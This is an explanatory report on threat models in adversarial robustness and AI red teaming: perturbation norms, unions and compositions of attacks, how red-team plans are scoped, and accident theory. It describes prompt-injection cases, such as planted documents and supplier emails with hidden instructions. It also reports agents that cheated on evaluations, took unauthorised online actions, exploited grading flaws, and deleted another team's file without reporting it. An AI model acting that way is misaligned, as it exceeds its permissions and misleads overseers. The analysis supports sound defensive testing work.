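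Security testers also need to separate attacks from ordinary mistakes. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, propose counting a failure as a successful attack only if there is a defined threat model, a feasible path for the attacker, observable behaviour that the model influenced, and a violation of something the system is meant to achieve. In their example, an attacker plants instructions in a document that a security assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious alert. This failure meets all four conditions even though nobody broke into a computer. If the assistant had misjudged the alert without the planted text, the failure would have been an ordinary mistake.

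### The worst-case formula

Researchers express robustness to an attacker as an optimisation problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, give the usual version, in which the developer chooses the model's parameters, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer and f is the model. The attacker adds a perturbation δ from the allowed set Δ. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and E is the average over examples. For each example, the attacker picks the perturbation that causes the highest loss, and the developer looks for parameters that keep the average of these losses low. In *adversarial training*, developers approximate this by repeatedly searching for perturbations that cause a high loss and training the model to answer correctly on the perturbed inputs.

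The set Δ is the boundary. Everything inside it counts, however unlikely it is, and everything outside it is ignored. The usual choice is a *distance ball*, which contains every perturbation up to a certain size, ε. Researchers measure the size of a change to an image in several ways, called *norms*:

- ℓ₀ is the number of pixels changed.
- ℓ₁ is the sum of the changes to all the pixels.
- ℓ₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
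- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any pixel.

A common limit on changes to small photographs is an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. This means the attacker may change every colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by up to 8. A person would usually still recognise the picture.

The formula still averages over examples, so it can hide the worst images. If a model withstands every allowed perturbation on 68 per cent of test images, an attacker who can wait for the right moment needs only one image from the other 32 per cent.

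### One perturbation or several together

A developer who wants protection against more than one kind of perturbation can state the requirement in two ways. Under a *union*, the attacker may use any one of the listed kinds, while under a *composition*, the attacker may apply several of them to the same input, one after another.

For example, suppose an image has only two pixels. Perturbation A can change each pixel by up to 1 unit (an ℓ∞ ball), and perturbation B can change the two pixels by up to 1.5 units in total (an ℓ₁ ball). If we plot the change to the first pixel against the change to the second, the changes A allows form a square with area 4, and those B allows form a diamond with area 4.5.

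The square and the diamond overlap except at their corners, and together they cover an area of 5. If the attacker can apply A and then B, the reachable changes form an octagon with an area of 20.5, about four times as large. For example, A can change the pixels by (1, 1) and B can then add (1, 0.5), for a total of (2, 1.5), which is outside both the square and the diamond.

If each perturbation can be zero, the composition of two threat models, in which an attacker can apply both perturbations to the same input, contains their union, in which the attacker can apply only one. A model that is robust to the composition is therefore robust to the union, but it may be robust to the union and still fail when both perturbations are applied together. The phrase "robust to A and B" is ambiguous because it can refer to either the union or the composition.

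They can also define something in between. If each unit of A or B uses some of the attacker's resources, the allowed set could contain every mixture within a total budget. The requirement would then depend on how much each unit is assumed to use, and somebody would have to justify those amounts.

### How models cope with a union of perturbations

Early work found that protection against one kind of perturbation carried over poorly to others. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) extended the worst-case formula to unions of perturbation types by letting the attacker choose the norm as well as the perturbation. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) reported a trade-off: models trained against several kinds of perturbation failed to reach competitive robustness to more than one.

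The problem persists in recent tests. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked 30 published models under four norms, using 1,000 images per test. The table gives the percentage of small photographs that five of the models still classified correctly under the strongest perturbation found. The perturbation limits were 12 for ℓ₁, 0.5 for ℓ₂ and 8/255 for ℓ∞.

| Perturbations used in training | ℓ₁ attack | ℓ₂ attack | ℓ∞ attack |
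|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 10.4% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| ℓ₂ | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ₁ | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| ℓ₀ | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Union of ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

The model in the first row would look strong in a test that used only ℓ∞ or ℓ₂, yet ℓ₁ attacks defeat it on almost nine images in ten. The model trained against ℓ₂ alone beats the union-trained one in every column, though this doesn't show that union training is useless, because the models differ in more than the perturbations used in training. The results show that developers can't infer which attacks a model will withstand from the ones they trained it on.

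*Auto-ART* (2026) found a similar pattern across ten models from a public ranking. The models' worst result over several norms was on average 23.5 percentage points below their ℓ∞ result. Averaging over the norms instead of taking the worst result showed only about half of that drop.

*Union accuracy* is the share of inputs that a model gets right under every listed kind of attack. As *S2O* (2026) points out, it can't exceed the lowest accuracy for a single norm. Zhang and Wang compared three training methods designed for unions. The best of them, in its default setting, gave these results on two sets of photographs:

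| Condition | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58.3% | 73.6% |
| ℓ₁ attack | 28.4% | 67.6% |
| ℓ₂ attack | 36.5% | 54.3% |
| ℓ∞ attack | 19.7% | 42.0% |
| Union of all three | 18.2% | 39.7% |

In both columns the union accuracy is only slightly below the ℓ∞ accuracy. If the three attacks had succeeded independently on the images the model normally gets right, the union accuracy for CIFAR-100 would have been about 6 per cent. The attacks mostly succeed on the same images, which fits the 2019 finding that models tended to withstand either all kinds of perturbation on a given input or none. Adding a norm to the union may therefore lower the union accuracy only slightly, unless the model handles that norm badly.

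Even so, an attacker with a choice of three small perturbations could defeat the best of these models on most images. A larger version of the same model raised the union accuracy only to 19.5 and 42.9 per cent. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews several other approaches, including new training objectives, larger models and groups of models, and concludes that their gains remain limited.

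### Why a measured score can be too high

Testers can't try every perturbation in a ball, so they search for damaging ones. The accuracy they report is therefore an upper limit on the system's true accuracy under attack, and a better search may lower it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long series of defences that looked strong until somebody designed an attack for them. Researchers in one study circumvented 13 such defences.

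A change that improves a model's accuracy under a standard attack can also make the model easier to defeat for someone who knows its design. This happened with Zhang and Wang's model, which contains several *experts*, versions of some of its layers that specialise in different norms, and a router that picks an expert for each input. When the researchers let the experts specialise more, accuracy on ImageNet-100 under a standard ℓ∞ attack rose from 42.0 to 47.5 per cent. But accuracy fell from 38.2 to 15.7 per cent under an ℓ∞ attack that steered inputs to the ℓ₁ expert and fooled that expert at the same time.

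The size of the ball also affects which model looks best. When Scionis and colleagues repeated a standard ranking with balls of different sizes, 17 of 20 models for small photographs moved at least five places under ℓ₂. A developer who picks a model from a ranking at one size accepts that size as the boundary, perhaps without considering whether it suits the application.

### How models cope with compositions

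Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, tested combinations of up to six perturbations: rotation, an ℓ∞ perturbation, and changes to hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. Their attack searched for the order and strengths that did the most damage. They also trained models against such combinations. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet as they combined more perturbations.

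| Perturbations applied | Standard training | Trained against ℓ∞ | Trained against compositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Hue and saturation | 45.8% | 33.9% | 48.2% |
| Also rotation and brightness | 25.8% | 14.4% | 42.2% |
| Also contrast | 21.1% | 9.0% | 38.9% |
| Also ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.8% |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks alone made the model less robust than a standard one to every attack from hue to contrast, so protecting it against one threat weakened it against others. Training against compositions helped considerably, but all six attacks combined still succeeded on 88 per cent of images.

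The order of the perturbations also affected accuracy. On small photographs, a model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had an accuracy of 87.0 per cent without an attack. This fell to 10.8 per cent when all six perturbations were applied in a random order, and to 3.7 per cent when the attacker chose the order. A model trained against compositions had an accuracy of 82.1 per cent without an attack, 32.3 per cent with a random order and 21.8 per cent with a chosen one. Engineers who test natural degradations can often take the order from the physics of the camera, but an attacker who edits images digitally can choose it.

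These models date from 2022, and the 2026 results above concern unions, so it is unclear how far newer models have closed the gap. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports somewhat encouraging results for natural conditions, with models trained on combined changes in contrast and brightness right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for the alternatives.

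### Attacks on one sensor or several

The same distinction applies to a system that combines sensors. A requirement to withstand an attack on either the delivery vehicle's camera or its lidar covers the union of two sets of attacks. Requiring the vehicle to withstand attacks on both at once covers a larger set, because any change to the camera image can be combined with any change to the lidar data.

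Vassilev and colleagues report that combining several types of data made models more resilient in some studies, but that models in other studies were vulnerable to attacks on every type of data at once. They list testing such models as an open challenge. Much of the recent work they have in mind combines images with text, so it is only indirect evidence about cameras and lidar.

We would expect the mixed results because comparison checks can expose an attack on one sensor but not two false inputs that agree.

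No detector can withstand an attacker who fully controls both the camera and the lidar, because none of its data would then depend on what is in the street. A requirement must therefore either limit how much the attacker can change each sensor's data or assume that at least one sensor remains intact. The second option limits the number of compromised sensors, much as the single-failure rule for aircraft limits the number of failures. Whether it is reasonable depends on which sensors an attacker can reach. If the camera and lidar sit side by side, anyone who can reach one can reach the other. A third sensor inside the vehicle, or one that works on a different principle, would make the assumption more reasonable.

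### Do distance balls describe real attackers?

Critics object that hardly anyone who attacks a real system needs to keep changes to the input small. In 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that research on defences had mostly studied abstract games unconnected to any specific security problem. Someone who wants a delivery vehicle to fail to detect a pedestrian doesn't care whether a person would notice the change to the image, because nobody is looking at it.

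Evidence from real attacks supports this. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else. Vassilev and colleagues also summarise a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, using simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of computing an optimal perturbation.

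That study may understate how often attackers use sophisticated methods, though. It sampled pages that had left the detector uncertain, so it would have missed any page whose well-computed perturbation made the detector confidently wrong. Attackers also have no reason to use harder methods while simple ones work.

Distance balls can also be too broad, so a model might fail a test because of changes that no attacker in the threat model could make. A ball allows every pixel to change independently, which an attacker could do by editing the image file but not by putting tape on an object.

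Supporters reply that a ball is precise and testable. Two laboratories can attack the same model within the same ball and compare their results. Researchers can sometimes also prove that no perturbation in the ball will change the answer, whereas nobody can prove anything comparable about "whatever a vandal might do". One method is *randomised smoothing*, in which a system classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. This gives a guarantee against small ℓ₂ changes for some inputs.

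*From Approximation to Emergence* calls the perturbation ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests models on kinds of perturbation they were not trained on. It also acknowledges a gap between its artificial perturbations and the real world, but defends them as a way to compare design choices. Even that use has limits, because when Hsiung and colleagues re-ranked the ten leading models from a public ℓ∞ ranking under compositions of perturbations, the two orders had little in common.

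Robustness to changes within a small ball around the image is best treated as a minimum requirement. If a tiny change makes the detector lose a pedestrian, that failure matters whether or not an attacker would make the change. Engineers still know little about how a detector that passes will handle tape, masks or larger changes.

An allowed set can be precisely defined without being a ball. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) concerns a classifier that helps align a device in a particle accelerator. Its threat model reflects the signal's real path to the classifier, including earlier processing and correlated noise across readings. The paper's stricter measure counts an attack only if the altered signal could occur under that threat model.

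Engineers can also search over arrangements of objects instead of pixels. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) varied the layout of simulated driving scenes. They looked for collisions at very low speed, which lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, because they aimed to avoid cases in which no vehicle could have stopped. Engineers could limit the same kind of search to what an attacker can arrange.

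For the delivery vehicle, the allowed set might contain every opaque patch that covers up to a tenth of the lens, in any position and any light in which the vehicle operates. This set is closer than a distance ball to what a vandal could do, and a tester could search it just as systematically. It leaves out grease smears, which blur the image without blocking it and would need a separate set.

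## How do AI red teams decide what is in scope?

A program can search every opaque patch that covers up to a tenth of a camera lens, but people can write too many different things to a language model for anyone to test them all. Red teams therefore work from a plan that limits what they try. Any combination of attacks and faults outside the plan goes untested, however likely or harmful it is.

The warehouse agent from the earlier example is a language model that orders supplies. In this version, it also reads suppliers' emails, a filter screens those emails for hidden instructions, and a manager must approve any order above €5,000. The owner hires a red team for two weeks.

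### The choices in a red-team plan

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) lists questions that a team should answer before it starts. They include what it is testing, which safeguards are already in place, which threat model it will use, what would count as success, and whether its resources realistically match the adversary's. For the warehouse agent, a narrow answer to any of these could exclude something important:

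| Choice | A narrow answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | The agent reveals confidential prices | An email that makes the agent order too much |
| Attacker's skill and resources | One person writing emails by hand | A program that tries thousands of variations |
| Access | The attacker can only send emails | A supplier who can also edit a catalogue that the agent reads |
| Number of attempts | 100 emails | An attack that works once in 1,000 tries |
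| Safeguards | The email filter is on | An attack that arrives while the filter is down |
| Model or whole system | The language model alone | Two orders of €4,900 that both avoid the manager's approval |

Even if each of the six choices had only two answers, the team could write 2⁶ = 64 different plans. A statement that the agent "passed red teaming" could refer to any of them.

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recommends choosing the harms first and then working backwards to the ways an adversary could cause them, as an analyst does with a fault tree. To identify the harms, the red team considers what the system can do and where people use it. Advanced abilities can create new ways to attack a system, but a less capable model can also cause harm, depending on where it is used.

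Which safeguards the team leaves on determines whether it tests an attack alone or an attack combined with a failure. Testing with the email filter off shows what the model does when a malicious email reaches it, while testing with the filter on shows whether one email can get past both the filter and the model. Testers often use the filter-off test to study the model, but if the filter can fail unnoticed, the test also represents a real situation in which an attack coincides with a latent failure. A team that thinks only about attackers may never ask how long the filter could be down.

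### The number of attempts

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people try to make AI models misbehave. In a month-long contest held with the UK's AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts to produce 44 specified harmful behaviours in 22 models, and about 62,000 attempts (3.4 per cent) succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025).

If each attempt has the same probability of success, p, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

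P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 3.4 per cent per attempt, a tester would find nothing in ten attempts about 70 per cent of the time. With 100 attempts, that chance falls to 3 per cent.

Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports an attack success rate of 100 per cent on Gray Swan's platform, but also says that a violation occurred about once every 25 chats. The two figures are compatible if the first is the share of targets on which at least one attack worked.

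Zou argues that fixed tests give a false sense of security because their attacks do not adapt to the model's answers. Between 15 and 50 per cent of the attacks also worked on other models. A limit on attempts against the warehouse agent may therefore do little to hinder a real attacker, who could practise on a different model and send the agent only the emails that worked.

### Threat modelling from cybersecurity

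Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported a planning stage before the test or an attack on the conventional software. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component. The papers may not cover everything that working teams do, but if they are roughly accurate, neither group is testing attacks that combine weaknesses in AI components with weaknesses in conventional software.

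Sinha and colleagues also point out that individually safe components can be vulnerable when combined, and that a system with insecure components can still be secure if it has suitable controls. For example, a model that often obeys instructions hidden in emails might be tolerable if it couldn't spend more than €50 without approval.

They recommend that AI red teams adopt several practices from cybersecurity:

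- The team writes down a specific threat model and keeps to it.
- It builds profiles of particular attackers from intelligence reports and system records, and updates them often.
- It gives priority to weaknesses that would do serious harm and that attackers are likely to exploit.
- It agrees *rules of engagement* with the system's owner, which set the scope, the permitted methods and the legal protections for the testers.

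A realistic threat model can also rule out tests that only look important. Critics of research on *jailbreaks* (inputs that make a model break its developer's safety rules) object that many studies never check whether an attacker could find the same forbidden content with a web search.

Opponents of the merger think AI differs so much from conventional software that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Some want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers do not limit themselves to one kind of flaw. That is a good argument for a shared scope, but the remedies may still have to differ. Programmers can often fix a conventional flaw with a small change to the code, while many known weaknesses of AI models have no fix. Sinha and colleagues accept this and suggest treating each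 unfixable weakness as a class, with individual attacks as instances of it. Once a team has shown that hidden instructions work on the warehouse agent, it would learn more by finding out what damage those instructions could do than by collecting more examples.

### Testing the wider system

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue for a much wider scope. They separate *micro-level* red teaming, which tests the model, from *macro-level* red teaming, which examines seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The team would ask at inception whether the problem needs AI, and would check at deployment what happens when an update fails and engineers have to restore the previous version.

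This allows combinations that a test of a finished model can't include. If restoring the old version of the warehouse agent also restored an old email filter, a known attack might work again for a few hours. However, no team could examine all seven stages in two weeks. Majumdar and colleagues cite CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which considers AI red teaming one part of a larger programme of testing and evaluation. Ordinary testers could check that the restored version works, and the red team could then attack it.

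Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would require tools that do not yet exist and changes to how organisations work. They also acknowledge that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to probabilistic systems.

### Mapping what an attacker can influence

Allahbakhsh and colleagues offer a more manageable way to widen the scope. Before testing, the team draws up a map of every input that each kind of attacker could influence, whether directly or by leaving something for the system to find later. Their general categories might give this map for the warehouse agent:

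| Attacker | Inputs the attacker can influence |
|---|---|
| Outside supplier | Emails, invoices, online catalogue |
| Warehouse employee | Stock database, internal notes, feedback on past orders |
| Software vendor | Add-on tools, training data, model updates |
| Visitor to the warehouse | Barcodes, shelf sensors |

The map also shows which combinations need no extra access, such as covering both of the delivery vehicle's sensors in one visit. A supplier who controls three inputs can use them in 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations, and the team should include all seven. For example, a false catalogue price might look suspicious on its own but not alongside a matching invoice. Combinations from different rows require two attackers to cooperate or one attacker to have two roles, so the owner could reasonably exclude some of them and record the reason.

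### How risk modellers prune scenarios

People who estimate the risk from AI-assisted crime have to choose from the scenarios in a whole field, rather than those for one system. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines each scenario by an actor, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks, it sorts actors on a scale that runs from OC1 (amateur hackers) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states), developed by the research organisation RAND. It takes the targets from government lists of critical sectors such as healthcare and finance, and the types of attack from a study of real incidents.

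These categories give 560 combinations, or 112 for each of the five classes of actor. Murray and colleagues reduce the number in three ways:

- *Past incidents.* They prefer scenarios that have often happened, where records exist, but add a few with new features.
- *Plausibility.* They remove unrealistic combinations, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence target.
- *Help from AI.* They keep scenarios in which a language model would make attackers more capable, let them attack more often, or make a new kind of attack possible.

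Cybersecurity experts then check the selection. If modellers judge plausibility before considering how AI could help attackers, they could discard scenarios that AI has made possible. For example, an amateur attack on a defence target is implausible partly because amateurs lack the skill, which AI might supply.

For each remaining scenario, Murray and colleagues estimate four quantities, which in a simple version multiply together:

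annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues note that a capability may look tolerable alone but become a concern in combination with another, so modellers who assess capabilities separately can miss the combined effect. Suppose 200 groups each make five attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs €1 million, for an expected harm of €20 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm triples to €60 million.

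The models leave out some combinations to keep the estimates manageable. Murray and colleagues avoid steps whose outcome would change the attacker's path, which excludes attackers who change their plan after a setback. Red teams can test such attackers, but Murray and colleagues mainly use benchmarks as evidence because red teaming is expensive, applies to one model and soon goes out of date. Their selection rules also set no limit on the total risk of the discarded scenarios. NRC staff included such a limit in one of their alternatives to the single-failure criterion.

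### Matching the red team to a class of attacker

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same OC scale to red teams that test AI companies' defences against sabotage and the theft of model weights, the learned parameters that make up a model. It proposes a specification that states the team's expertise, size, time, budget, starting access and permitted methods for each class of attacker. Otherwise, a company could give its red team too little time, forbid the methods a real attacker would use, and still claim to have passed.

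According to Gekker and colleagues, commercial red teams can generally simulate OC3 attackers (persistent groups outside government) and some OC4 attackers, but none can fully simulate an OC5 state. They suggest that the company make up for the missing skill by giving the team an employee's credentials, entry to the building, full knowledge of the system, and the network access that an attacker could gain through an unknown software flaw.

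The plan assumes that the early steps of the attack have succeeded, so the red team can test combinations it could never have reached by itself. This resembles the FAA's practice of giving bad weather a probability of 1 when an aircraft has to fly in it. The test can't measure how difficult those early steps would be for a real attacker.

In a consultation with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research, such specifications ranked second for cost-effectiveness among the proposed priorities. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming to AI developers, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. RAND had independent reviewers examine the paper for this kind of bias. The ranking still deserves more caution than the case for matching a team's resources to the attacker's, which does not depend on who sells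 the service.

### What developers and official bodies disclose

AI companies describe their tests in *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model, and set out their policies in safety frameworks. Murray and colleagues report that these frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the risk itself, and attach safeguards to each threshold. An analysis based only on capabilities often misses how attackers behave, whom they target and how harm would occur. A reader may therefore learn that a model stayed below a threshold without learning which attackers, or which combinations of weaknesses, the company considered.

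Murray and colleagues list the risks that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Such a list settles which harms to examine, but "cyberattacks" could mean attacks by one amateur with a chatbot or by a state agency with thousands of attempts, so two developers could test for the same risk and produce results that nobody can compare.

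Majumdar and colleagues note that the security controls catalogued by NIST, the US standards agency, include red-team exercises that simulate adversaries' attempts to compromise an organisation's systems. The organisation still needs to choose which adversary to simulate.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an AI model as cheating if it goes outside the stated scope of a test or does something the rules prohibit. An automated monitor checks the record of each run for this. UK AISI tested the monitor on known examples and warns that it may miss some cheating, so the published rates are lower bounds. A written scope does not physically confine an agent. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents took unauthorised actions online during a UK evaluation.

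*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses red-teaming capacity by looking for published results on specific models, tests of whole systems or agents, arrangements for testing before release, and official guidance. These are useful signs of activity, but a developer could publish results for a specific model without saying how many attempts the testers made or whether the safeguards were on.

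Allahbakhsh and colleagues' minimum record for a successful attack would fill many of these gaps. It includes the threat model, the system's objective, the attacker's input, the sequence of actions, the resulting behaviour and why that behaviour violates the objective. It also includes the number of trials, the success rate, the test conditions, the practical impact and a suggested remedy. Developers should report most of these details even when no attack succeeds, because readers then have no example from which to infer what the team tried.

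### Gray Swan's 25 scenarios

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes results from 17 safety benchmarks. One measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

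Two other benchmarks measure how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Cheating | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Every model faces the same 25 scenarios, so readers can compare their cheating rates. The differences are large, and Faisal reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 per cent of the time. But the scores cover only those scenarios. If none combined a tight deadline with a broken tool, for example, a model that cheated only under that combination would score zero. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking for such gaps.

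The cheating score is an average over the scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, the same as a model that cheated in 4 per cent of runs in every scenario. An owner whose work resembled that one scenario should avoid the first model. Five repeats also give little information about a single variant. If a model never cheats in five independent runs, its true rate for that variant could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

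The weapons benchmarks limit the scope to one attempt. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of breaking the chemical safeguards would rise quickly:

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 100 | 76% | 99.7% |

The real figures could be lower if some requests never succeed, or higher if attackers learn from their failures. Either way, a fourfold difference on a single attempt may matter much less against an attacker who can keep trying.

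### What a red-team result supports

One successful attack proves that the tested system has a weakness under the tested conditions. Allahbakhsh and colleagues call the result conditional if the attack works only with certain settings or permissions. For example, if an email fools the warehouse agent only when its filter is off, the result is conditional, and its importance depends on how often the filter is off. Allahbakhsh and colleagues have a separate category for attacks that change a system's behaviour without defeating its purpose.

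The scoring must also be accurate. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) says automated red teaming usually involves an attacking model, a target model and a judge model that decides whether the attack worked. If the judge scores vague answers as dangerous, the red team will report weaknesses that do not exist, and it will overlook real ones if the judge misses disguised answers. Tests of what agents can do have a similar problem. CAISI, NIST's centre for evaluating AI, searched its own records and found agents that had obtained solutions improperly or exploited flaws in the grading.

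When a red team finds no weakness, it has evidence only about the kinds of attack it tried and the effort it put in. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the team can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of similar attempts would succeed. But an attacker with a success rate of just under 1 per cent would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts. The calculation also applies only to attempts like the team's own, and another attacker may use more effective methods.

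Gray Swan's contests show how much can depend on who does the testing. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get 26 models to break their rules, and succeeded 157,308 times. Only 1,179 people had any success, and the other 74 per cent found nothing, though some may hardly have tried. A developer who had relied on one of the unsuccessful testers could have concluded that the models were safe. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that in an earlier contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models by hiding instructions in material that agents read, and no model withstood them all.

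When a red team finds no weaknesses, the system's owner can make that result more informative by checking whether the team would have noticed one. Murray and colleagues ran a similar test on one of their expert reviewers by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. The warehouse's owner could plant ten weaknesses in a copy of the agent. If the team found only two of them, its failure to find others would be little evidence that the agent has none. If it found all ten, the evidence would be stronger, but only for weaknesses about as easy to find as the planted ones.

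## Can a list of credible combinations ever be complete?

A red team can find every weakness its client planted and still miss one that nobody thought of. Fault trees and lists of named events have the same limit, because analysts can write down only what someone has imagined or seen. Several accident researchers expect even careful analysis to leave gaps, though for different reasons.

### Why critics expect gaps

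The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), classified systems by two properties. In a system with *complex interactions*, parts affect each other in ways that operators can't see or didn't expect. In a *tightly coupled* system, each step follows quickly from the one before, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine in a way that nobody listed, and will spread before anyone understands them. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

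Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, while a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the command to close had been sent. Operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, objected in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001) that management failures explain the accident well enough, particularly failures to pass on information. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there cut back the emergency cooling. So the combination was on record, but no one had warned the operators at Three Mile Island about it.

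Regulators had similar worries before Perrow's book. The NRC's *Item C-13*, which goes back to a 1978 list of safety problems, covers multiple failures whose consequences and probabilities the single-failure criterion can't predict. Its examples include domino sequences and using the same sensors for both control and protection.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson argued that accidents can happen when no component has failed. One of her examples is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that sensors in the legs produced a brief false touchdown signal as the legs unfolded, and the software registered this as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that unfolding legs could produce such a signal, and the software met its written requirements. An analyst who lists the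 ways each part can break would find no fault in the sensors or the software.

John Downer's *737-Cabriolet* (2011) describes *epistemic accidents*, which happen because engineers relied on a belief that was reasonable at the time but false. In 1988, for example, a Boeing 737 lost a large section of its cabin roof over Hawaii, and a flight attendant died. The designers had expected any crack to stop at the next reinforcing strap and open a small flap, which would release the cabin pressure safely. Instead, many tiny cracks had joined up. Since engineers design their tests using the same beliefs, a design can pass every test and still be unsafe. Downer expects these accidents to be more common in innovative systems and to recur until somebody corrects the belief.

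*On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"* (2012), by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. A *perfect storm* is a rare conjunction of individually known factors, while a *black swan* is an event nobody could have foreseen with the knowledge available. Analysts can list a perfect storm and estimate its probability, provided they allow for dependence between the factors, but they can't list a black swan. Paté-Cornell complains that people use both labels as excuses for waiting until an accident happens.

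### Fukushima: one wave, many failures

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached reactor buildings that stood 10 metres above sea level. After it flooded most of the generators, the switchgear that distributed power from the others, and several of the batteries, the cores of three reactors melted.

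Losing the grid and the generators was a common-cause failure, because the same earthquake knocked out the grid directly and the generators through the tsunami it triggered.

The plant's operator, TEPCO, had assessed the site for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 its own trial calculation gave a height of up to 15.7 metres, but it asked for further study instead of building defences. Japanese guidance also let designers ignore a long loss of alternating-current power, on the assumption that power would soon return. Paté-Cornell argued that the disaster was not a black swan, because the region's records describe earlier great tsunamis, including one in 869. People had considered both the wave and the loss of power but left them outside the design basis.

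### Driverless taxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. When a car had low confidence, it could send a request for a remote worker to confirm it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that these checks dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

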